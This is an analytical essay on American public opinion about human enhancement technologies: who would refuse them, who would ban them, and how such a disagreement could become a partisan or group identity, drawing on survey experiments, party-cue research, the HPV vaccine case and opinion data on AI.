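Most polls ask whether a technology is a good idea or whether the respondent would use it. Neither answer shows whether the respondent wants to stop other people from using it, and a political conflict needs people who do. In October 2025, Immordino, Macis and two fellow economists asked 5,556 American adults about both personal use and the law, in a survey with quotas to match the national population. They report in *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026) that many people would refuse an enhancement on any terms, but very few of them wanted to ban it.

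### The design of the 2025 experiment

Each respondent read about one invention and answered questions only about that one. The researchers randomly varied four features of the description:

- **Benefit:** better skin, better resistance to infection, or better memory and concentration.
- **Mechanism:** an implant, a gene edit that affects only the person treated, or a gene edit that their children would inherit.
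- **Purpose:** restoring people to a typical level or taking them beyond it.
- **Risk:** a 1 in 100 chance of side effects, which were either mild and temporary, such as a rash, or severe and long-lasting, such as neurological damage.

A few extra versions about which workers would gain most brought the total to forty descriptions. Because people were assigned descriptions at random, differences in the average answers should come from the descriptions rather than from who read them.

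One of the forty describes an implant similar to the law student's. Respondents first read that biotechnology implants are small devices, on or in the body, that sense internal signals and release medication or stimulation. They then read that this implant would raise memory, focus and learning speed well above the levels in the general population, which could help with study, work and career. It would not alter the person's genes or pass to their children, but it carried the risk of severe side effects. Other respondents read a restorative version, in which the implant brought memory back to normal in people with a neurological condition or an old injury.

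Respondents then answered four true-or-false questions to check that they had understood the description, and the researchers excluded the 13 percent who got two or more wrong. The rest said whether they would adopt the technology if they could get it today. Those who declined a health or memory technology could use a slider to show how many extra years of healthy life, up to ten, or how large a pay rise, up to a doubling of salary, would make them consider it. Alternatively, they could tick a box saying that they would not adopt it "regardless of the benefit". Those who ticked the box are the never-adopters.

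Everyone also rated how strictly the law should regulate the technology, from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (a total ban on developing or using it).

### What made people refuse

About 53 percent said they would adopt the technology they had read about. The figure was 58 percent for health benefits, 51 percent for memory and concentration, and 48 percent for skin. The table shows how the other features changed the answers, with the benefit held constant. An asterisk marks a difference that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

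| Change in the description | Would adopt (percentage points) | Would never adopt (percentage points) | Desired regulation (0–10 scale) | Want a ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing instead of restorative | −5.5 | +8.2 | +0.16 | +0.7* |
| Severe instead of mild side effects | −5.2 | +3.5 | +0.22 | +0.7* |
| Inheritable gene edit instead of implant | +3.2 | −1.7* | +0.15* | +0.1* |
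| Non-inheritable gene edit instead of implant | +4.5 | −1.8* | −0.12* | −0.7* |

Describing the invention as an enhancement put off about as many people as changing the risk from a rash to brain damage. The effect was 7 points for health and 8 for memory, but only about 2 for skin treatments. People were slightly more willing to adopt gene editing, which worries many bioethicists, than an implant.

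In the full descriptions, the restorative and enhancing versions of each technology differ in substance, although Immordino and colleagues treat the change of purpose as only a change of wording. The restorative health treatment cuts infections to an average level, while the enhancing one gives immunity to common respiratory diseases. The restorative memory implant is for people with cognitive difficulties, so a healthy respondent would have no use for it, while one who imagined being injured would have a strong reason to say yes. The 5.5 points therefore probably reflect how much people felt they needed the technology as well as any moral unease about going beyond normal.

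About 28 percent of respondents who read about health or memory were never-adopters (27.0 percent in the paper's detailed results). The share was 32 percent for enhancing uses and 22 percent for restorative ones. Two-thirds of people who had at first declined a memory technology said no pay rise would change their minds.

### Protected values

The researchers think many never-adopters are expressing a protected value, one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of benefit. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca developed the idea in *Protected Values* (1997), arguing that these values are rules about actions and do not depend on how much harm the action does. Someone with a protected value about forests may therefore think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one, and may get angry at being asked to name a price. Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied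 very similar values, which they called sacred values. According to Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, people responded with moral outrage and "moral cleansing" (efforts to restore their own sense of virtue) when Tetlock's team asked them to consider trading such values for money.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The technology's purpose affected outright refusal more than twice as much as the severity of its side effects, although a person weighing risks and benefits should care a great deal about brain damage. When respondents chose their concerns from a list, 48 percent of never-adopters picked "playing God" or crossing moral or religious boundaries, compared with 28 percent of adopters. About 22 percent of each group picked inequality.

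But when never-adopters explained themselves in their own words, only 26 percent mentioned moral boundaries, human nature or religion, and 18 percent mentioned safety. A language model sorted these answers, and the researchers did not check a sample by hand. The pay slider also stopped at double the person's salary, so anyone who wanted triple could not say so. The 28 percent is therefore better read as an upper limit on principled refusal than as an estimate. It also does not measure how many people are bioconservatives, because a never-adopter may be refusing only for herself.

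Even sincere protected values can be less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, interviewed 50 students in Philadelphia about thirteen actions, including raising children's IQ through genetic engineering. Half said this was never acceptable, however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked these students to think of a benefit that might justify it, about half could. Thinking of an exception did not always change their answer. But in a later online experiment with other actions, the same exercise reduced the share of "never acceptable" answers from 48 to 34 percent, while answers about actions that people had not been asked to reconsider hardly changed.

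Real experience can change minds much more. In *Enhancing Conservatism*, Roache and Savulescu (2016) describe how Raymond Vande Wiele objected so strongly to IVF in the early 1970s that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it, but became co-director of an IVF clinic in 1983.

### Few refusers wanted a ban

Only 6.1 percent of respondents chose a total ban. The largest group, 44 percent, wanted to keep the technology legal under strict regulation, such as clinical trials, ethical oversight and long-term monitoring. Another 32 percent wanted moderate regulation, 15 percent wanted minimal regulation and 3 percent wanted none. Regulators already require clinical trials for new brain implants, so many of those who chose strict regulation were asking for roughly what exists.

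Only about 13 percent of never-adopters wanted a ban. Since never-adopters made up 28 percent of respondents, this suggests that about 3.5 percent of all respondents, equivalent to about nine million American adults, would both refuse the technology on any terms and forbid it to everyone else. This gap between refusing and forbidding is the strongest experimental evidence against a hard split, because never-adopters should be the easiest people to recruit to a preservation camp.

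The theory of protected values may explain the gap. If the value is a rule about one's own actions, a person can follow it without controlling anyone else. Baron and Leshner give the example of people who think they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if someone else will buy the shares and no trees will be saved. Similarly, a never-adopter can follow her rule by declining the implant, without a law that bans it for everyone.

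An older study points the other way. In 1996 Lim and Baron asked students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about twenty actions, including gene therapy on foetuses to enhance traits such as intelligence. Forty-eight percent of the 66 American students said this "should not be allowed under any circumstances", and 55 percent said the same of using drugs to raise the IQ of normal children. The Americans said other people were obliged to try to stop about three-quarters of the actions they would never allow, even if those people saw no such obligation. They called only a third of these actions a private matter.

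Differences in the response options could explain much of the contradiction between the two studies. Lim and Baron gave their students three options, one of which was a ban. Immordino and colleagues used an eleven-point scale on which only the last point was a ban, and survey respondents often avoid the ends of a scale. The last point also meant banning the technology altogether, so someone who wanted to forbid the memory implant to healthy students but keep it for people with dementia had no way to say so and would probably have chosen strict regulation. Since the surveys in the previous section found that many people want this distinction, 6 percent probably understates support for banning enhancement alone.

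The students were also judging what could be done to a foetus or a child, while the 2025 respondents were deciding about themselves. It is easier to say "I wouldn't, but you can" about an adult's implant than about an embryo, because someone else makes the choice for the person the embryo would become. Tolerance would therefore probably be weakest for embryo selection, which is already on sale.

Some of the Americans in the 1996 study combined strong condemnation with a belief in privacy. Lim and Baron summarised their attitude as the view that people who do such things are wrong but "can go to hell without my help", and suggested that this might keep a society stable despite deep moral disagreement. The Singaporean students, who were the most opposed to the gene therapy (67 percent would never allow it), explained in discussion that they thought only the rich would be able to afford it.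 An objection about fairness can therefore look absolute on a questionnaire.

### Who wanted a ban

*Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) supports the idea that refusing an enhancement and wanting to ban it are separate judgements. It reports four studies of healthy young people and drugs to improve their social, emotional and mental traits. Their view of whether an enhancement was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but did not predict whether they would take it. They were more reluctant to change traits they saw as central to who they were, such as ease in company, than traits like concentration. This difference disappeared when advertising slogans presented the drug as enabling a person's true self instead of enhancing it.

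The 2025 experiment shows a similar pattern. Immordino and colleagues asked how much purity, tradition, disgust, divine approval and naturalness mattered to people's judgements of right and wrong. After adjusting for other traits, each extra point on this six-point measure went with a 1.3-percentage-point rise in the share wanting a ban, but the share who would never adopt did not clearly change. So moral conviction seems to affect what people want from the law more than what they would do themselves. The low support for a ban therefore looks less secure, because a campaign that persuaded people an enhancement is immoral could raise support for a ban without changing how many would use it.

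Each additional point of trust in doctors and scientists, on a five-point scale, was associated with a share of never-adopters about 4 percentage points lower and support for a ban about 2 percentage points lower. Solomon and colleagues similarly found that distrust of the health care system predicts concern about gene editing.

Religion mattered less than the Pew surveys suggest. People who attended services more than once a week reported more ethical concern, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, but after adjustment they were not clearly more likely to refuse or to want a ban. That comparison may hide some of religion's influence, because the adjustment includes the question about divine approval, which is partly a measure of religion, and because frequent attenders were only 7 percent of the sample. After adjustment, Christians were slightly less likely than others to want a ban.

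The questionnaire had no questions about party or political ideology, so the experiment cannot show whether the few people who wanted a ban were spread across both parties or concentrated in one, which would greatly affect their influence.

### Whether the tolerance would last

All these choices were hypothetical, and most respondents knew little about the subject. About 35 percent had never heard of human enhancement technologies, and another 36 percent had heard of them but did not know much. Some answers were plainly not serious, including at least one offer to pay a billion dollars. The 53 percent figure for adoption may well be too high, since it is easy to agree to hypothetical brain surgery. The low support for a ban is harder to dismiss, because demanding a ban in a survey is just as easy and few people did. But respondents had never met an enhanced person or lost anything to one,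 and may have had little reason to care what others did.

No party or movement had told respondents what to think, either. The experiment included a mild test of what might happen if someone raised the subject first. A random half of respondents began by saying how they expected enhancement to affect well-being, access and ethics, and they also answered the ethics questions before deciding whether to adopt. This reduced the share who would adopt by about 7 points and raised the share who would never adopt by about 6. Support for a ban did not clearly change, and respondents wanted slightly less regulation.

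A few neutral questions changed the refusal rate nearly as much as describing the invention as an enhancement did. This suggests that many never-adopters had not made up their minds before the survey, and that publicity alone could produce more of them. It is also some evidence that thinking about the social effects of enhancement does not by itself make people want to forbid it. A campaign, however, would also argue for a particular law and name the people it was meant to stop.

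The most serious doubt is whether people would stay tolerant if other people's enhancement began to harm those who refuse it. Respondents had more ethical concerns about technologies for memory and concentration than about those for skin or health, and agreed more strongly that it would be unfair if only people who could pay benefited. Yet they wanted less regulation of these technologies than of skin treatments, by about one point on the ten-point scale. The researchers infer that people see the problem as one of access and would rather subsidise memory enhancement than restrict it. The claim about subsidies is too strong, because although respondents supported subsidies for memory enhancement more than for skin treatments, average support for subsidies across the whole survey was slightly below the neutral midpoint.

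Some respondents read that people in jobs requiring a college education would gain most from a memory implant. They worried more than readers of the skin scenarios that it would make it harder to move up in society, but they were no more likely to want a ban. This is mildly reassuring, but they read only that some people would gain more than others, not that they themselves would lose a promotion to a colleague with an implant. Wider access would help a poor student who wants the implant, but not a competitor who would never use one. If refusing began to hurt that competitor's career, simply declining the implant would no longer be enough, and she would start to see a ban as self-defence.

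The experiment also did not measure how refusers and adopters felt about each other. The 1996 study gives some reason to expect bad feeling. American students who held a protected value against an action usually thought that anyone who defended it was acting only out of self-interest, and they reported more anger than students who opposed the action but would allow exceptions. Those answers covered all twenty actions, most of them unrelated to enhancement. Still, someone who would never get the implant could want it to stay legal but be unwilling to work for a person who has one.

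## How a disagreement becomes a group identity

Few people in these surveys had heard a party leader or preacher tell them what to think about brain implants, so their answers mostly show opinions not yet tied to parties or other groups.

### Opinions without a party

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) that most voters' opinions are only loosely connected to one another. In interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960, a person's view on one issue was a poor guide to their view on the next, and many people answered the same question differently two years later. Only about 2.5 percent clearly judged politics by an abstract standard such as liberalism or conservatism. Converse thought that a small number of politicians and writers combined views into packages, and that other people learned from them "what goes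 with what".

Nothing about the memory implant ties it to a party. A conservative could condemn it as an insult to God's design or defend it as a free choice in a free market. A progressive could object that only the rich will get it or defend it, like abortion rights, as a matter of control over one's own body. Each party has respectable reasons to take either side, so whichever side its leaders choose will probably seem natural to its voters.

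### From leaders to followers

Race in the United States is the classic case of a party division that leaders began. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) reports that Republicans in Congress were more liberal than Democrats on racial desegregation in the years after the Second World War. In the 1958 elections, liberal northern Democrats replaced several liberal Republican senators. The parties' Senate voting records began to shift the following year, and by 1980 they had swapped sides.

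The public began to see a clear difference between the parties on race only around 1964. In 1960, when interviewers asked which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 23 percent named the Democrats, 21 percent named the Republicans and 56 percent saw no difference. Carmines and Stimson estimated that changes in the Senate took about four years to show up in the racial attitudes of each party's supporters. Those attitudes kept moving apart through the 1970s, even though race had become less prominent in politics.

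In the statistical model, clearer perceptions of the difference between the parties affected sorting only by changing how warmly people felt towards each party. Voters who knew where the parties stood but did not care would have had no reason to change anything. The evidence for this exact sequence is a little thin because it comes from about fifteen surveys, with assumptions filling the years between them, and several of the trends turned at nearly the same time. The evidence for the lag between politicians and voters is more convincing.

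A party's position can also change without its leaders changing their minds. Adams (1997), in *Abortion*, found that the parties in Congress moved apart on abortion mainly because new members replaced old ones. A party could come to oppose enhancement in the same way if its primary voters or donors slightly favoured candidates who opposed it.

Once people know their party's side, those who disagree with it can change their view, change their party or put up with the mismatch. Most of those who resolve it change their view. In *On-Line Appendix for The Partisan Sort*, Levendusky (2009) followed Americans whose ideology came into line with their party between 1994 and 1996. Seventy-five percent of them had changed how liberal or conservative they called themselves, 9 percent had changed party and 16 percent had changed both. The main book, *The Partisan Sort*, concluded that most of the public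 had responded to more extreme leaders by bringing their party and ideology into line, without becoming more extreme themselves.

When people disagree with their party, whether they change their party or their view seems to depend on how much they care about the issue. Carsey and Layman (2006), in *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, argued that people who know where the parties stand tend to change party if they think the issue is important and adopt their party's view if they don't. A Republican who thinks the memory implant degrades human dignity might leave a party that embraced it, while one who merely finds it creepy would more likely get used to it.

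Social circles can then narrow, even if people do not choose their friends by party. *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades* (2021) describes a computer model in which people follow different news sources and react to what their contacts treat as important. They end up in politically uniform networks even though they do not know one another's politics. These networks are also worse at passing on news, so their members miss stories they would have wanted to hear. If only one side's networks carried reports of an implant's side effects, people on the other side might not understand the concern.

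### A worked example

Suppose a country has two equally large parties, A and B, and 40 percent of the public opposes enhancement. In the unsorted version, 40 percent of each party is opposed. In the sorted version, 70 percent of party A and 10 percent of party B are opposed.

| | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed in party A | 40% | 70% |
| Opposed in party B | 40% | 10% |
| Opposed in the whole public | 40% | 40% |
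| Correlation between party and position | 0 | 0.61 |
| Chance that a random pair from different parties disagrees | 48% | 66% |
| Chance that a random pair from the same party disagrees | 48% | 30% |

For two equal parties, the correlation between party and opinion is half the gap between the parties divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the public that is opposed. With 70 percent of party A and 10 percent of party B opposed, the correlation is 0.30 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.61. Two people from different parties disagree 66 percent of the time, which is the chance that the member of A is opposed and the member of B is not (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) plus the chance of the reverse (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). Two people drawn at random from the whole public still disagree 48 percent of the time, but sorting has made disagreement less common within parties and more common between them.

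Getting from the first version to the second requires many people to change their views or their party. If each party has 100 members, 30 people in A must become opponents and 30 in B must become supporters, together 30 percent of the public. Alternatively, 30 opponents could leave B for A while 30 supporters leave A for B. In either case, a national poll would show 40 percent opposed throughout, so the change would not appear in its results.

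If people had 80 percent of their political conversations within their own party, they would meet disagreement in 37 percent of all their political conversations, down from 48 percent. But 35 percent of those disagreements would be with members of the other party, up from 20 percent, so people would have more reason to associate the opposing view with that party.

American opinion is much closer to the unsorted version. Solomon and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between political orientation and support for gene editing. In this example, that correlation would mean about 47 percent opposed in one party and 33 percent in the other. The comparison is rough because they measured people's positions on a political scale, not which party they supported.

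### Which party would take which side

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and two colleagues at Cornell University (2019) tested whether the parties could have ended up with different positions. They recruited 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, for two online experiments. In the first, 2,271 people gave their opinions on twenty statements about possible future controversies, including robot lawyers, cryptocurrency and genetic information. The researchers chose statements on which neither party leaned strongly one way.

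The researchers randomly divided participants into ten separate "worlds" of about 230 people. In two worlds, everyone answered independently. In the other eight, a message and a red or blue font showed which party had so far been more likely to agree with each statement in that world. Each new answer updated the tally for the next person, and participants didn't know that other worlds existed.

When people answered alone, the parties did not differ significantly on any of the twenty statements. With the party information, the average gap between the parties rose from about 10 points to 29 among people with a strong party identity, and from 8 to 21 among everyone else. But on 13 of the 20 statements, the parties' positions were not the same in every world: Democrats were the keener side in some and Republicans in others. For example, Democrats supported the statement about genetic information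 and Republicans opposed it in two worlds, while the reverse was true in two others.

The first few people to answer had a great deal of influence. The party gap among the first ten correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later. The gap among people who answered alone was a weaker predictor, with a correlation the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

In the second experiment, 2,310 people competed for a $100 prize by predicting which party would favour each statement. They also had to pick an explanation for their party's position before giving their own opinion. Party influence was weaker here, and the answers of people who had worked alone predicted the outcome better than those of the first ten movers (0.69 against 0.42). Macy and colleagues think these tasks drew attention to the content of each statement. Parties' choices are therefore probably less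 arbitrary on issues that people stop to think about.

A later reanalysis explains when an early accident can last. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, compared two quantities in a choice between two options. The first, d, is how much more likely people are to choose the more appealing option when both are equally popular. The second, M, is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it goes from slightly behind to slightly ahead. If M is larger than d, the less appealing option can stay in front permanently, and the probability that it does is at least

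2(M − d)(1 − d) ÷ [(1 − d)(1 − d + M) + 2M].

With M at 0.2 and d at 0.1, this is about 13 percent. Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked the rule against three sets of experiments, including Macy's. The less appealing side finished ahead at least once on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and on 5 of the 26 where it was not. In one experiment about matters of taste, researchers gave the less popular option a false lead of about 110 to 10, but it lost that lead on all seven questions.

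Macy's design made it easier for a chance early lead to last than it often would be in real life. Participants saw which party was ahead but not by how much, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a huge one. The experiment also had no churches, lobbyists or news reports, which could strengthen an early lead or overturn it. But real voters also often know only which party is for something and which is against it.

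The initial gap between the parties on enhancement depends on the question. Pew found little sign that party affects whether Americans think brain chips or embryo editing are good ideas, so if a dispute began over either one, chance could have a large effect on which side each party took. But the parties already differed on regulation. Democrats would be much more likely to become the party of restriction if the first big fight were over safety rules, though Republicans could easily take that side if it began with churches opposing embryo selection.

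A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that the parties would divide if they took up the issue, but should be much less confident about which party would oppose enhancement. As in Macy's separate worlds, resistance may attach to the left in one country and the right in another. The parties may also never take up the issue. Carmines and Stimson noted that most issues lie dormant most of the time, and that the few that transform parties seem inevitable afterwards but are "almost unknowable" beforehand.

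### How far people follow their party

A party cue is information about which party or leader supports a proposal. In the best-known experiment on party cues, reported in *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) gave students a welfare proposal that was either very generous or very strict. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told students which party supported the proposal, most sided with their own party, whether the proposal was generous or strict. They denied that the label had influenced them, though they thought it would influence other people, especially their opponents.

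Donald Trump had at various times supported both sides of many political issues, which created an unusual opportunity to repeat this test on real policies. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Barber and Pope truthfully told some people that he backed a liberal policy and others that he backed the conservative alternative. Republicans tended to move in whichever direction he was said to favour, and those who knew little about politics moved most.

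People follow party cues more when the parties are visibly far apart. Levendusky showed people diagrams of politicians from each party, either clustered near the centre or standing at opposite ends. Those who saw the polarised diagram were more likely to take their own party's position. Similarly, the share of Americans who see important differences between the parties has tracked the distance between them in the House of Representatives over time, with a correlation of 0.89.

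However, arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this on 24 policy issues in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. Arguments changed people's minds about as much when their own party's leader took the opposite side as when they heard nothing from the leader. A campaigner against embryo selection could still win over some supporters of a party that endorsed it.

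Strong prior opinions further limit the influence of cues. Levendusky examined people who disagreed with their party's leaders on an issue in 1992 and checked what they had done by 1994.

| Issue | Moved their view towards the party | Moved their party loyalty towards the view | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services and spending | 35% | 14% | 5% |
| Defence spending | 30% | 9% | 15% |
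| Aid to minorities | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Abortion | 14% | 22% | 30% |

The rest changed both, or moved further out of step with their party. Abortion is the exception, and Erikson (2024), in *Abortion Opinion and Partisan Choice*, similarly found that ideologically engaged voters, especially women, more often changed party to match their view of abortion than changed their view to match their party. On school busing, which mixed Black and white pupils by sending them to schools outside their neighbourhoods, most Democrats simply rejected their party's position. The party's 1972 platform supported busing, but 71 percent of Democrats in that year's survey gave the most conservative answer available. Levendusky adds that Democratic leaders were divided, so opponents of busing could find respected figures in the party who agreed with them.

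The first rows of the table may overstate parties' influence on opinion. If Converse was right that many people answer survey questions almost at random, some of those who gave an unusual answer in 1992 would have moved back towards the middle by 1994 without hearing from any politician. Among people who disagreed with their party, that change would look like following the party. The contrast with abortion still shows which opinions are more stable.

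Enhancement currently looks more like the spending questions than like abortion. In 1992, fewer than 1 percent of people had no opinion on abortion, compared with 10 percent on defence and 15 percent on government services. In Pew's 2021 survey, between 30 and 40 percent were unsure about brain chips and embryo editing. Many of the never-adopters in the 2025 experiment also seemed undecided.

A smaller group, people who think embryo selection violates a sacred rule, would be harder to persuade because their objection is strong and easy to understand, like Americans' objection to school busing. If Republican leaders embraced the technology, many evangelicals would probably stay Republican and still oppose it. They would keep the issue from dividing people entirely along party lines, and Democrats who disliked the technology would have Republican allies.

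### Two vaccines

A product can become a group symbol while a similar one stays out of politics. Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) are both sexually transmitted infections that can cause cancer. American health authorities recommended vaccines against both for all children of a certain age, though the HPV recommendation at first covered only girls. States required the hepatitis B vaccine for school with little controversy. *A Tale of Two Vaccines—and Their Science Communication Environments* (Kahan and Landrum, 2017) reports that over 90 percent of young teenagers had received it when the fight over the HPV vaccine was at its height.

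They trace the difference largely to decisions by Merck, which made the HPV vaccine Gardasil. In 2006 the company sought fast-track approval, which restricted the first approval to females because cervical cancer was the threat serious enough to justify a fast review. Newspapers were soon writing about a "promiscuity" vaccine for young girls. Merck then paid for a national campaign to have state legislatures require the vaccine for school, working through Women in Government, a group that religious conservatives associated with sex education and abortion rights.

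Merck also gave money to Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered girls to have the HPV vaccine before attending school. Reporters discovered the contributions, the legislature overturned Perry's order, and Merck abandoned its campaign for mandates. By 2016 only Virginia, Rhode Island and Washington, D.C. required the vaccine. Public health boards, which attract little attention from parties, normally decide which vaccines to require. Religious conservative groups had publicly said they would not oppose the HPV vaccine's approval if nobody tried to make it compulsory through legislation.

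Two vaccines are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so a parent can accept that vaccine without thinking about a daughter's sex life. An earlier experiment by Kahan and colleagues, which Kahan and Landrum describe, avoids some of these problems by changing only the apparent values of the fictional public health experts who argued for and against the HPV vaccine.

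Balanced information about the HPV vaccine pushed people with traditional, individualistic values and people with egalitarian, communal values further apart. The division was greatest when an expert who shared a group's values defended the view the group already leaned towards, and an expert with the opposing values attacked it. The division disappeared when the experts swapped positions, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who shared their values. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news reports presenting the vaccine as a fight between groups also increased the division.

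Defenders of a technology can turn a disagreement into a group identity by insulting its critics. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, showed people a message that treated doubts about childhood vaccines as part of a general hostility to science. Readers began to divide over vaccines along the same lines as they did on climate change and marijuana. A company that called opponents of embryo screening "anti-science" could help them gain supporters.

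How enhancement reaches the public may therefore matter as much as what it does. A memory implant that neurologists first recommend to dementia patients would follow roughly the hepatitis B route. If parents or employers first heard of it through a lobbying campaign led publicly by a well-known partisan, its path would be closer to that of the HPV vaccine. The HPV dispute was milder than headlines suggested. By the early 2020s, about three-quarters of American teenagers had received at least one dose, so many families evidently followed their doctor even when people on their political side disapproved. Such a division can become much larger, as it later did over Covid-19 vaccines.

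### When sorting produces hostility

Sorting and affective polarization tend to rise together, but people can sort without coming to dislike the other side. Levendusky counted the things people liked and disliked about each party before and after they sorted, and subtracted the dislikes from the likes. Between 1992 and 1996, their net score for their own party rose from 0.66 to 1.02, and their score for the other party fell from −0.50 to −1.12. The fall is the more reliable result. People who never sorted had almost the same gap in warmth towards the parties in both years. But some people may have sorted because they had come to dislike the other party.

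Lilliana Mason's explanation is that identities reinforce one another when they align. In *"I Disrespectfully Agree"* (2015), she found that people whose party and ideology matched were more biased towards their own party, angrier and more politically active, even when their positions on issues were moderate. Race, religion and place can also align with party. For a rural evangelical Republican whose party opposes the implant, an insult to the implant's opponents also insults her church, her neighbours and her party. A Democrat who worships at the same church has friends on both sides, and so has more reason to ignore the insult.

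Mason's account helps explain why the worked example could turn out peacefully or badly. With 70 percent of A and 10 percent of B opposed, a third of cross-party pairs still agree. If the 30 percent of A who dissent are spread across its congregations and towns, most members will know one. If they all live in a few cities, other members can dismiss them as not really belonging.

Sorting can also make the same disagreement look larger. *How opinion variation among in-groups can skew perceptions of ideological polarization* (2025) presents a model in which people judge differences of opinion against the range they are used to on their own side. When their side becomes more uniform, an opponent whose views have not changed seems further away. The paper applies the model to German opinion on climate change and finds that perceived polarization could change differently for different groups. In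 party B, where only one member in ten opposes enhancement, opposition that once sounded ordinary might begin to sound fanatical.

Existing hostility can drive sorting too. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (2025) reports that Americans now dislike the other party more than they like their own. In its mathematical model, that imbalance is enough to split a population, because people avoid whatever the other side has adopted. More contact between the parties makes a split more likely in the model, since it gives people more behaviour to react against. If this is roughly right, a prominent Democrat getting a memory implant could put Republicans off implants, even if neither party had a policy on them.

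Sorting would probably produce little new hostility if people did not know or care where the parties stood, or if they had close ties across the divide. It might also add little in the United States, where partisans already dislike each other so much. The greater change there could be in whom they dislike. An implant or an edited child could become a sign of party membership, as masks did in 2020, and strangers would then react to people on that basis before knowing how they voted.

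Much depends on whether enhancement joins the existing disputes or replaces some of them. *Elite-level issue dynamics* distinguishes these possibilities in a study of House of Representatives votes from 1971 to 2008 on subjects such as guns, abortion and the environment. In issue evolution, a new conflict cuts across the old ones and can displace them, while in conflict extension the parties add it to their existing disagreements. A rural evangelical and a trade unionist who both opposed enhancement might become allies under issue evolution. Under conflict extension, they would already be on opposite sides over guns and abortion, and one of them would be under pressure to stop opposing enhancement.

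## Whether opinion on AI is sorting into camps

American parties have taken little interest in enhancement so far, but they have begun to argue about AI. Opinion on AI is therefore the closest current test of whether people tie their views of a new technology to identities they already hold. The test is imperfect because people can dislike AI without opposing enhancement. An illustrator who dislikes AI but would welcome a memory implant would still count as an opponent of technology in most AI polls.

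Few researchers have asked the same people about both AI and human gene editing. *Who Is Skeptical About Scientific Innovation?* (Veckalov, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 614 Dutch people about AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing to find which beliefs best predicted scepticism about each. Spirituality and an aversion to tampering with nature predicted scepticism about all three. Religiosity consistently predicted scepticism only about gene editing. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), political ideology was not usually a main reason for scepticism about AI.

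Wariness of AI and opposition to human enhancement overlap only partly. People who dislike tampering with nature tend to be wary of both chatbots and embryo editing, while a churchgoer may object to embryo editing but happily use a chatbot. A movement against AI would reach some of the people a preservation camp needs, but it could miss many of the religious Americans who objected most to enhancement in Pew's surveys. The Dutch sample was small, though, and finding that the same traits predict both attitudes does not show how often one person holds both.

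In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 American adults what using AI in science and technology would do (*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Sixty-six percent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 59 percent that it would cross boundaries that should never be crossed. Since those shares total 125 percent, at least a quarter of respondents must have agreed with both. Evidently many people can expect AI to extend human limits without welcoming it.

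In the same survey, 26.5 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits. That is close to the share of never-adopters in the 2025 enhancement experiment, 28 percent, and the wording of the two questions is similar. But nobody knows whether the same people tend to hold both views. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by asking one sample both questions.

### Eleven value profiles in 24 countries

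If AI were dividing people into camps, those who share a general outlook on life should also tend to share a view of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) tested this with the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Its latest wave, which began in 2024 and 2025, covers 40,960 respondents in 24 country samples. Of those who chose a side on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57 percent said good.

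The researchers first grouped people without using their answers about AI. They took 243 other items, on subjects such as religion, family, trust and immigration, and used a computer program to condense each person's answers into ten numbers. A second program merged people with similar numbers into groups. The researchers settled on eleven groups, or profiles, and then looked at what each had said about AI.

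Groups formed partly from people's answers about AI would almost certainly disagree about AI. The Swiss survey of cyborg technologies formed its groups from people's views of those technologies, so some difference between the groups' views was inevitable.

The table shows seven of the eleven profiles, including the most and least favourable.

| Profile | Share of sample | Favourable to AI, among those who chose a side |
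|---|---|---|
| Secular, liberal about private life, less trusting of institutions | 9.3% | 62.2% |
| Religious, traditional, active in associations | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Religious mainstream, fairly well connected to institutions | 12.7% | 60.6% |
| Religious, restrictive, poorer, in favour of redistribution | 18.4% | 60.3% |
| Highly secular, cosmopolitan and liberal | 9.9% | 54.1% |
| Hostile to immigrants and other outsiders | 4.9% | 51.1% |
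| Religious and restrictive about family life, but not authoritarian | 8.8% | 49.1% |

Knowing someone's profile therefore helps very little in predicting their view of AI. Differences between profiles accounted for only 0.70 percent of the variation in individual answers. Even if the sample had been split evenly between the top and bottom profiles, the figure would have been under 2 percent. By comparison, in the sorted version of the earlier worked example, party accounts for 37.5 percent of the variation in positions on enhancement.

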